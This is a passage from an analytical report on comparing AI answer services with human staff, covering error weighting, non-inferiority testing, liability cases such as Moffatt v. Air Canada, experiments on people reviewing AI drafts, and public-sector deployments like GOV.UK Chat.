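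A developer can also change the result by making the AI decline when it is unsure. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*, which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). With a weight of 4, the AI should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Suppose such a threshold turned 11 of the AI's wrong answers and 15 of its correct ones into non-answers. The AI would then have 70 correct answers, 4 wrong answers and 26 non-answers, and would beat the staff at any weight. This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, which the developer would need to test on the service's own questions.

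The scoring so far has treated a non-answer as 0, as if the user gave up. In practice, many of the 35 people the staff could not help will ask elsewhere. The next table shows how the verdict changes if they all consult a specialist who answers 60% of questions correctly and declines the rest, or a poor source that is right 40% of the time and wrong 40%.

| Where the 35 users go | Final result for the staff's users | AI is better if |
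|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60 correct, 5 wrong | *w* is below 2.5 |
| The specialist | 81 correct, 5 wrong | *w* is below 0.4 |
| The poor source | 74 correct, 19 wrong | always |

With the poor source, the staff's callers end up with more wrong answers than the AI's users, despite the staff's caution. This happens whenever the other source gives wrong answers to more than about 29% of the people who turn to it (10 ÷ 35). The tests of library desks and helplines did not follow people after a failed enquiry, so nobody knows which row best describes those services. Calling real users a week later would give a rough idea.

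### Whether an AI's wrong answers do more harm

The rule gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether it came from staff or the AI. Several arguments imply that the AI's errors should have a larger weight. If a wrong answer from staff has a weight of 1, the AI in the example remains better as long as its own wrong answers have a weight below 2. If the staff weight is 2, the AI's can be only about a sixth higher before staff become the better choice.

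The simplest of these arguments concerns volume, which multiplies a service's benefit along with its harm. A chatbot that receives a million questions and gets 15% wrong gives 150,000 wrong answers and 850,000 correct ones. A helpline that receives 200,000 and gets 5% wrong gives 10,000 wrong answers and 120,000 correct ones. Higher volume increases a service's overall effect, whether good or bad, without changing the weight of each error. It does justify a larger test before launch, because a mistaken decision to deploy would affect more people. Evans and colleagues' worry about scale is mostly about deliberate deception, which would once have required many accomplices to carry out in large volume.

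A chatbot may also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. At a given error rate, this does not change the number of wrong answers. If 100 topics each attract 1,000 questions, a 5% error rate produces 5,000 wrong answers, whether five topics are always wrong or every topic is wrong 5% of the time. Repetition is worse when the harms compound, as when thousands of people miss the same deadline and overwhelm an appeals office. It also makes asking again useless, whereas a caller who rang a Medicare drug-plan centre twice could get two different answers and be warned by the contradiction.

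However, the operator can correct a repeated error for everyone with a single fix. When a customer complained about false information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The US tax service, by comparison, had to retrain its staff before the next filing season. But somebody has to report an error before it can be corrected quickly, and only about one in ten news sources told the newspaper about a mistake. People and AI also differ less than this comparison suggests, because staff who read from the same faulty script repeat its errors too, and Full Fact found that some chatbot answers changed from day to day.

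The harm also depends on whether the user notices the error. If users catch half of a service's errors before acting on them, and an error they catch does no more harm than a non-answer, the effective weight is half as large. Users may have trouble catching a chatbot's errors because its false answers sound as fluent as its true ones. Kulveit and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, so developers have had little reason to train models to express doubt.

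Staff can be just as misleading in tone. Those on the Medicare drug-plan lines were nearly always polite and clear, but their answers were often wrong or incomplete. A chatbot can also give users a link to check, which is harder to do over the phone, though users may not follow it. Researchers could compare the two properly by giving volunteers the same false answers by chat and by telephone, and counting how many acted on them.

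### Blame and legal liability

Organisations may also fear AI errors because they may attract more blame than human ones. Lehner and Yeo, of the research organisation MITRE, describe a September 2023 report which found that the self-driving taxis General Motors' Cruise division ran in San Francisco caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's licence, and General Motors took its self-driving taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo argue that the reaction was so strong because a human driver would not have made that mistake.

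They show the effect with invented numbers for a hospital that uses AI to help read cancer scans. The AI raises the average value of diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 per patient. But when it leads a clinician to miss a cancer that the clinician would have found alone, the hospital loses a further 30 points if a review discovers the error, which happens 80% of the time. When the AI finds a cancer that the clinician would have missed, the hospital gains 5 points if this is discovered, which happens only 1% of the time. After these and two smaller adjustments, the hospital's own score falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 it would have without the AI.

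*w* should not include this kind of blame if the aim is to measure harm to users. But the blame helps explain why an organisation might reject a service that would benefit its users. An organisation that expects no liability has the opposite incentive, because its users bear all the harm from wrong answers.

Evans and colleagues feared such a gap in liability, because many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive and it is hard to say what a chatbot intends. Negligence does not require that intention, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on that ground. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website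 where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the request.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it had not done so. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

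The case also illustrates how hard such errors are to notice, since neither the link nor a phone call to an employee revealed the mistake. Moffatt called Air Canada on the day of the chat to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications.

Reasonable care is closer to Rane's position than to a required accuracy rate. The tribunal did not ask how often the chatbot was right or whether staff would have done better, so a favourable comparison with staff might not have saved the airline. Such a comparison could still be evidence that a company took care before launch, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision but treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

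The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. Article 15 does not mention a human baseline, so it resembles a fixed standard, but it gives no minimum figure.

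That number may come from technical standards, but these are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Annex III covers uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so a chatbot that only explains the benefit rules may fall outside it.

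The European Union postponed these dates in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 15, but allow the Commission to limit the duty for some regulated products if other EU laws protect people at least as well. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. It is hard to judge whether the Act demands too much accuracy until regulators say what level they consider appropriate.

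### Testing for "no worse by more than a margin"

An organisation may be willing to accept an AI that is slightly less accurate than its staff, because it is cheaper or open all night. Drug regulators face a similar choice when a new treatment need not be better than the old one, and they use a method called non-inferiority testing. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), researchers choose a margin *M* before the trial, which is the amount by which the new treatment must not be worse. If *C* is the effect of the established treatment and *T* that of the new one, the trial has to show that

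*C* − *T* < *M*

The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for *C* − *T*, and the new treatment passes only if the upper end of the interval is below *M*.

Suppose an AI passes only if the test shows it is no more than 5 points less accurate than staff. Staff answer 60% of 400 questions correctly, and the AI answers 62% of another 400 correctly. The AI is 2 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 6.8 points, so it could be as much as 4.8 points behind, and it passes. With the same scores on 200 questions each, it could be as much as 7.6 points behind, so it fails. A smaller test makes it harder to show that the AI is within the 5-point limit.

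An ordinary significance test has the opposite bias. In the pathology study, the chatbot scored 0.65 points below the faculty, but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.30), and the researchers concluded that its answers were "comparable". But a small enough study will fail to find a significant difference between almost any two groups. To show that the answers were comparable, the researchers would have needed to set a margin and rule out a larger gap.

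Failing a non-inferiority test does not prove that a system is worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, used a margin of 0.10 and only 15 tasks. Four of its six test runs failed only because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin, so the study needed more tasks.

A system can also pass while being measurably less accurate than the staff. For example, an AI that is 2 points behind, with an interval from 1 to 3, still meets a 5-point margin. The organisation accepted that possibility when it chose the margin. But if each new version only has to come within 5 points of the last, accuracy could fall by almost 20 points over four updates, so every version should be compared with the original human baseline.

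Under a useful FDA rule, the margin can never be larger than the whole benefit of the established treatment over a placebo. For an advice service, the counterpart of a placebo is whatever users would manage without the service. Suppose people searching on their own find the right answer 50% of the time and staff give it 60% of the time. The staff add 10 points, so a 10-point margin could allow an AI that adds almost nothing. A 5-point margin would preserve at least half of the benefit. An organisation that compares its AI with staff therefore also has to measure how well users do without the service to tell whether its margin is too generous.

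*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a method for deciding whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators. It uses a margin that grows as the annotators disagree more, which makes sense for subjective labels. On a helpline, the same approach would give an AI the most leeway on the questions that staff answer least consistently, which are often the ones where callers most need a reliable answer.

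A factual service needs two margins, one for the correct-answer rate and one for the wrong-answer rate. In the earlier example, the AI gave 25 more correct answers per 100 than the staff, so it would easily pass a test on correct answers alone. But it also gave 10 more wrong answers per 100, so it would fail if the margin for wrong answers were perhaps 2 points. The organisation should choose both margins, like the weight *w*, before it sees the results.

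A poor test makes it easier for a weak AI to pass. The EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, warns that a trial that can't detect real differences will make two treatments look more alike than they are. Likewise, a weak AI will score much like good staff if the questions are so easy that everyone gets 95%, or if the answer key has many random errors. The draft adds that passing does not by itself settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

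Researchers can avoid some of the argument about *w* by measuring what happens to users. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* is the protocol for testing a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy. Its non-inferiority margins include 1.1 points on a standard bowel-cleanliness scale. A wrong answer can lower that score only if the patient follows it. Most advice services have no outcome this easy to measure, but a tax agency could check whether people who used its chatbot filed correct returns.

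## Experiments on people reviewing AI answers

An organisation can have an AI system draft each answer and a person check, edit or approve the draft before anyone uses it. This arrangement is called human review or a "human in the loop". It may not be safer than relying on staff or the AI alone, because reviewers can introduce errors into right answers as well as correct wrong ones. The more accurate the AI is, the more of the answers they review will already be right.

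### When review makes answers more accurate

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that reviewers put right, and *f* the share of its right answers that they spoil. Accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review adds (1 − *a*)*c* and takes away *af*, so it helps only when

*a* < *c* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

If reviewers correct half of the wrong answers they see and change one right answer in 20 to a wrong one, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or about 91%.

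| AI alone | After review | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.0% | +17.0 |
| 80% | 86.0% | +6.0 |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 95% | 92.8% | −2.2 |
| 99% | 94.6% | −4.4 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. To improve on an AI that is 90% accurate, they have to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones, and at 99% accuracy the required ratio rises to 99. Upgrading the AI can therefore make a useful review harmful even if the reviewers work as before. In practice *c* and *f* may change too, because the errors that a better AI still makes are probably harder to spot.

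The formula counts only correct answers. A reviewer who doubts a draft but can't fix it may withhold it, making it a non-answer. If an AI gets 85 of 100 questions right and a reviewer withholds 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, but the wrong-answer rate falls from 15% to 5%. Under the decision rule for deployment, that review is worthwhile if the weight *w* of a wrong answer is above 1. The experiments below mostly measure accuracy, so they would not show this benefit.

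These experiments also make different comparisons, which are easy to confuse. Comparing a person working with an AI to the person alone shows whether staff should have the AI, while comparing the pair to the AI alone shows whether the reviewer makes the answers more accurate. The hardest test is whether the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. If a person scores 50%, an AI 90% and the pair 80%, researchers could truthfully report that the AI raised the person's accuracy by 30 points, even though the reviewer lowered the AI's by 10.

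### Caseworkers with a food-benefits chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested human review on questions much like those benefits counsellors answer. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with an average of four years of experience. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the US food-benefits programme once called food stamps, and often for a dozen or more other programmes.

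Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. One asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Auditors who check SNAP cases for errors wrote the answer key, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. AI models had produced the suggestions beforehand. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100% by choosing how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw.

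| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their accuracy | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

People with AI help did better than people without it in all three groups. Caseworkers with a chatbot were about as accurate as the weaker chatbots alone, but they began to fall behind when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and they scored roughly 20 percentage points or more below the best ones. Going from a medium to a high-accuracy chatbot raised the caseworkers' accuracy by only 3 points. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% for the control group.

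The experiment was modelled on Nava's real chatbot for caseworkers, which answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. Caseworkers who saw chatbots with accuracy in that range answered 73% correctly. On these questions, passing on the chatbot's answers would have been more accurate than having a caseworker review them.

Gosciak and colleagues also compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions, using only the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The control group answered 38% of these correctly. Accuracy was 73% after a right suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one, which is slightly worse than guessing at random among four or five options.

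Caseworkers answered wrongly after 27.1% of the chatbot's correct suggestions and correctly after 18.5% of its incorrect ones, so the formula gives a break-even of 0.185 ÷ (0.185 + 0.271), or about 41%. On these questions, their review would lower the accuracy of any chatbot that was right more than 41% of the time. The pair would beat an unaided caseworker only if the chatbot was at least 36% accurate. The pair would therefore beat both the chatbot and the unaided caseworker only if the chatbot's accuracy was between 36% and 41%, and by little more than a percentage point at most.

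On the easy questions, which were only four of the 35, no level of chatbot accuracy would have let the pair beat both the caseworker alone and the chatbot alone. A wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy on these questions from 75% to about 30%. The pair would have beaten the caseworker alone only if the chatbot was at least 81% accurate, but the chatbot alone would have beaten the pair once its accuracy passed about 67%.

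The estimated limit of 41% applies only to the 35 questions, which were harder than the full set. On the full set, the caseworkers kept up with considerably better chatbots. The estimate assumes that *c* and *f* don't change with the chatbot's accuracy. This is fairly safe here, because the caseworkers agreed with the suggestions about equally often whatever the chatbot's quality.

### Overreliance and underreliance

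The caseworkers accepted some wrong AI answers (overreliance) and rejected some correct ones (underreliance). On a question with several options, a caseworker who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong option.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical tends to make them accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones, and telling them to be more trusting tends to do the opposite. To reduce both mistakes, reviewers must distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, which these caseworkers mostly couldn't do. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and whether they followed one seemed to depend more on their general readiness to agree than on whether it was right.

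As an AI improves, underreliance becomes the more harmful mistake. At the rates from the 35 questions, caseworkers using a 95% accurate chatbot would lose about 26 points of accuracy by rejecting right answers and about 4 by failing to correct wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues likewise conclude that unused correct suggestions are the much larger problem as chatbots get better.

The experiment may underrate caseworkers. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, though at work they could open the policy manual. The questions came from the kinds of errors auditors find, and the caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. When several wrong suggestions were available, the researchers chose the most plausible, which would have made the errors harder to spot than usual.

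Other features of the experiment made the chatbot look better. Nobody had to work out what to ask it, and the correct suggestions were the most helpful that experts could find. In a separate check of 89 questions, Nava's chatbot got 85% right in multiple-choice form but 76% when it had to answer in its own words. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because busy caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

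### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Caseworkers with a chatbot did better than caseworkers alone but worse than a good chatbot alone, which is the usual pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

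People working with AI scored 0.64 higher on this scale than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second result depended on which of them was better. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the contrast clearly because the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. By the review formula, people in the bird task must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%, even if they changed none of its right answers.

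Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the caseworkers' trouble, since they knew the answers to only half of the questions. It is only a hypothesis, because the experiments differed in many other ways. It also implies that review tends to work best where staff are already more accurate than the AI, which is where an organisation has the least reason to use AI.

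The same researchers published an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. A person and an AI working together did better than the person alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35, so newer AI had not changed the pattern.

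The second figure rests on much less evidence. The update contains 1,955 effect sizes comparing the pair with the person, but only 171 (9%) came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can be used to test whether AI helped people, but not whether the pair did better than the AI alone. The test is also slightly biased against the pair because it compares the pair with whichever of the two scored higher in each experiment. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the higher scorer tends to be the one that was lucky.

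Neither average is specific to factual questions. The experiments measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and their results varied widely. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose from fixed options (−0.27). On tasks where people created something, the difference was not statistically significant (+0.19). Answering a caller's question involves both kinds of task, since the reviewer decides what is true and then writes it up.

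The two analyses also differ on explanations. In the earlier one, showing people the AI's explanation made no significant difference, while in the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains could come from people accepting more of the AI's suggestions, which helps when the AI is usually right, even if people don't get better at catching its errors.

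### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Patients who consult a chatbot alone must review its answers without professional training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios that described the participant as the patient. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

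The researchers assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

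Given the full text of a scenario, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who could search the web, were no worse than the chatbot users at choosing an action and significantly better at naming a condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate on conditions at more than 40%.

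Much of the loss happened before users had an answer to review. In real conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, because users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Small differences in wording also mattered. According to Science News, one user told GPT-4o about "the worst headache ever" and was correctly told to seek immediate help. Another with the same symptoms wrote of a "terrible headache" and was told to rest in a dark room, although the scenario described bleeding around the brain.

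In the review formula, *a* is a fixed property of the AI, but users in this experiment lowered it from about 95% to 69% on average. The rest of the loss came when they chose from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists contained an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

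Part of the gap between the chatbots and their users may come from the scoring. A response counted as correct if any condition it named matched the doctors' list, which favours longer lists, and users gave short ones. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse than they did.

The models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues doubt that better knowledge would solve the problem, because the chatbots already gave the right answer in nearly every case when they had all the facts. A newer model might do better by asking more questions, as a doctor does when taking a history. The experiment can't show whether it would, and the researchers found that simulated patients are a poor substitute for human participants. When an AI system played the patient, it named a relevant condition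 61% of the time, and its results also had no relation to which scenarios real people found difficult.

The caseworker experiment supplied both the question and the chatbot's answer, so it left out this source of error. A caseworker who knows which facts about a client matter might get a better answer from Nava's chatbot than the client would. Neither study tested this possibility, although it may be one of the better reasons to keep a person between an AI and the public.

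### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Doctors who answer patients' messages are better able to catch errors than the public, and some hospitals now give them AI drafts to edit. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third gave the AI instructions for revising its draft. Two other surgeons then rated each of the 432 answers without knowing which method had produced it.

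The surgeons rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the handwritten ones. They rarely rated an answer as harmful, doing so 14 times for the handwritten answers, 7 for the edited drafts and 5 for those revised by instruction. Editing a draft took 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds for writing one.

This result clearly favors surgeons working with GPT-4o over surgeons working alone, at least when those working alone typed quick replies that averaged 90 characters. It shows much less about the value of review. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly, so more than three-quarters of the "edited" answers were GPT-4o's own text. The study also had no separate group of unedited drafts for raters to score, so the edits may have improved the answers, made no difference or made them slightly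 worse.

Some edits were clearly important. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a surgeon corrected it to say that they do for some steps. Another said not to eat for six hours beforehand, when two would have been enough. But surgeons also let through advice they disagreed with. One would have told a patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in a recommendation to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

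Sharma and colleagues did not plant known errors in the drafts, so the study cannot show what share of the errors the surgeons caught. An unedited draft might have been correct, or the surgeon might have missed a mistake. A test with planted errors would give *c* directly, and the drafts without planted errors would give *f*.

Clinicians seem more selective in real use than the surgeons were in the experiment. At a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies available to them between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Many of the messages never received a reply, so the low figure may not reflect underreliance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and also reports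 low uptake in live trials, where clinicians nearly always edited a draft before sending.

Choosing which drafts to use is a form of review, and clinicians seem to do it fairly well. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians had used, compared with 0.69 before that selection. The checker raised false alarms, so the exact numbers are doubtful. But false alarms alone would not explain such a large difference unless the checker raised more of them on the kinds of draft that clinicians avoid.

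Human review can also be very effective when the draft is poor and the reviewer knows what it should contain. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in dentistry and other health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled words are easy to notice, but the paper warns that omissions may be harder to catch, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

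### Conditions under which the pair beats both

A trial at Kyoto University Hospital found one of the clearest advantages for human review. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned 21 doctors to write documents for six fictional eye patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Seventeen finished. Specialists scored the documents from 0 to 10 without being told who had written them, and also scored the unedited drafts.

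| Document | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor editing AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The pair had the highest average for both documents. Its lead over the doctors alone was statistically significant only for the referral letters. Only one specialist scored each case, so a single rater's taste could have influenced the result. The scores cover style and conciseness as well as accuracy.

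Still, the outcome fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, because the doctors alone were better than the AI alone. The doctors could also check every statement in the draft against the full patient record, while the caseworkers could check a suggestion only against their memory. The AI in Kyoto was a small, fast model from early 2025, and a better one might have outscored the doctors and left them less to add.

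Access to evidence also affected accuracy in fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies that skilled raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly. Ordinary participants recruited online judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% by majority vote among several people.

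The researchers kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and had people review only the 280 sentences where it was lowest. On these sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the reviewers' majority verdict 71.3%. Using the majority verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. In terms of the formula, people could no longer wrongly overturn the AI's more reliable answers, because they never saw them.

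The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations from sources helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%, reducing errors by almost a third.

That result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off for "least sure" on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. But the method also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs, so the choice does not explain the whole gain. The method takes a lot of human work, since each doubtful sentence needed verdicts from several people.

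Sending people only the doubtful cases works if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong and people do better than the AI on those cases. A follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found that this often fails. It used a wider range of problems, including hard science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying.

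| Method | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, doubtful cases to unaided people | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, the same with evidence | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, doubtful cases to unaided people | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

In the later study, only 8.9% of the questions were ones that people got right and the AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The actual gain was 0.4 percentage points, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

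Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. On 122 questions, that lead is far too small to show that people did better than the AI. Nearly all the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they were not significantly better at overruling wrong ones.

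Reviewers may soon have little left to do on short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of a sample from SimpleQA Verified right, so the researchers left those questions out of the combined tests, and individual participants averaged 79.8%. To improve on 98.3%, reviewers would have to correct wrong answers at about 58 times the rate at which they changed right answers to wrong ones. Few people could do that without checking every answer against a source.

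In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Xu and colleagues had the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure of. On the questions the AI was least confident about, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points for a set that required web searches and by 25 points for questions about long texts. It made no difference to how well people spotted deception, perhaps because the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether someone was lying.

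The person could also answer first and have the AI check the answer, but this order has had little testing. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The review formula still applies with the roles swapped, but *a* is now the person's accuracy, which makes review look more favourable. Caseworkers who get 49% right on their own would benefit from nearly any checker that corrects a larger share of wrong answers than it spoils of right ones. If it corrected half of the wrong answers and spoiled a tenth of the right ones, their accuracy would rise to about 70%. But an AI that good might score higher by answering the questions itself, so a trial would also need to measure the AI alone.

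The benefit of review can also change as reviewers gain experience. By the later rounds of the DeepMind experiments, participants had become better at fact-checking. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer helped, and the more directive assistance now made them less accurate. The results of a single trial before launch may therefore be wrong a year later, even if the AI stays the same.

An organisation could keep measuring by slipping drafts with known errors into its reviewers' normal work and stopping any they miss before users see them. If reviewers caught half of 100 planted errors and spoiled 5% of 400 drafts known to be right, the margins of error would be about 10 percentage points on *c* and 2 on *f*. The break-even accuracy would then lie between about 85% and 95%. The organisation could justify reviewing an AI that is 75% accurate and stopping routine review of one that is 98%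 accurate, but it could not tell whether to review one that is 90% accurate.

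## What happened when public services deployed AI answers

Some public services use AI to write answers or drafts, and they have judged the results against quite different baselines. They also differ in who checks the AI's work. GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, answers the public directly. Caddy drafts answers for charity advisers, and a supervisor checks each draft first. In Colorado, officials who decide unemployment claims tested an AI that drafts questions for them to edit.

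### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built its first chatbot prototype in July 2023. The chatbot finds passages of published guidance that match a user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them, with links to the pages. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), published by the service, describes a test in which it invited 1,000 users to try an early version based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires, though the published findings give no percentage. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

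In two later pilots, 10,136 people used a web version and 641 used the chatbot in an app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76%, the earliest benchmark, to 90%. The chatbot also answered 88% of the questions within its scope, now that it could ask users to clarify ambiguous ones. The Government Digital Service credits the gain in accuracy to its data scientists and better language models. It doesn't say whether both accuracy figures come from the same questions, so easier questions could explain part of the rise.

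User satisfaction barely changed, from just under 65% of 157 survey respondents in the first test to 64% in the later app survey, which apparently had 45 respondents. That second sample is too small to show a modest improvement. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy at library desks.

Subject experts and automated tools score GOV.UK Chat's answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of GOV.UK's published content, and many of those that fail address only part of the question. The share of false answers is therefore probably well below 10%. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, so the team may already have the data to separate false answers from incomplete ones.

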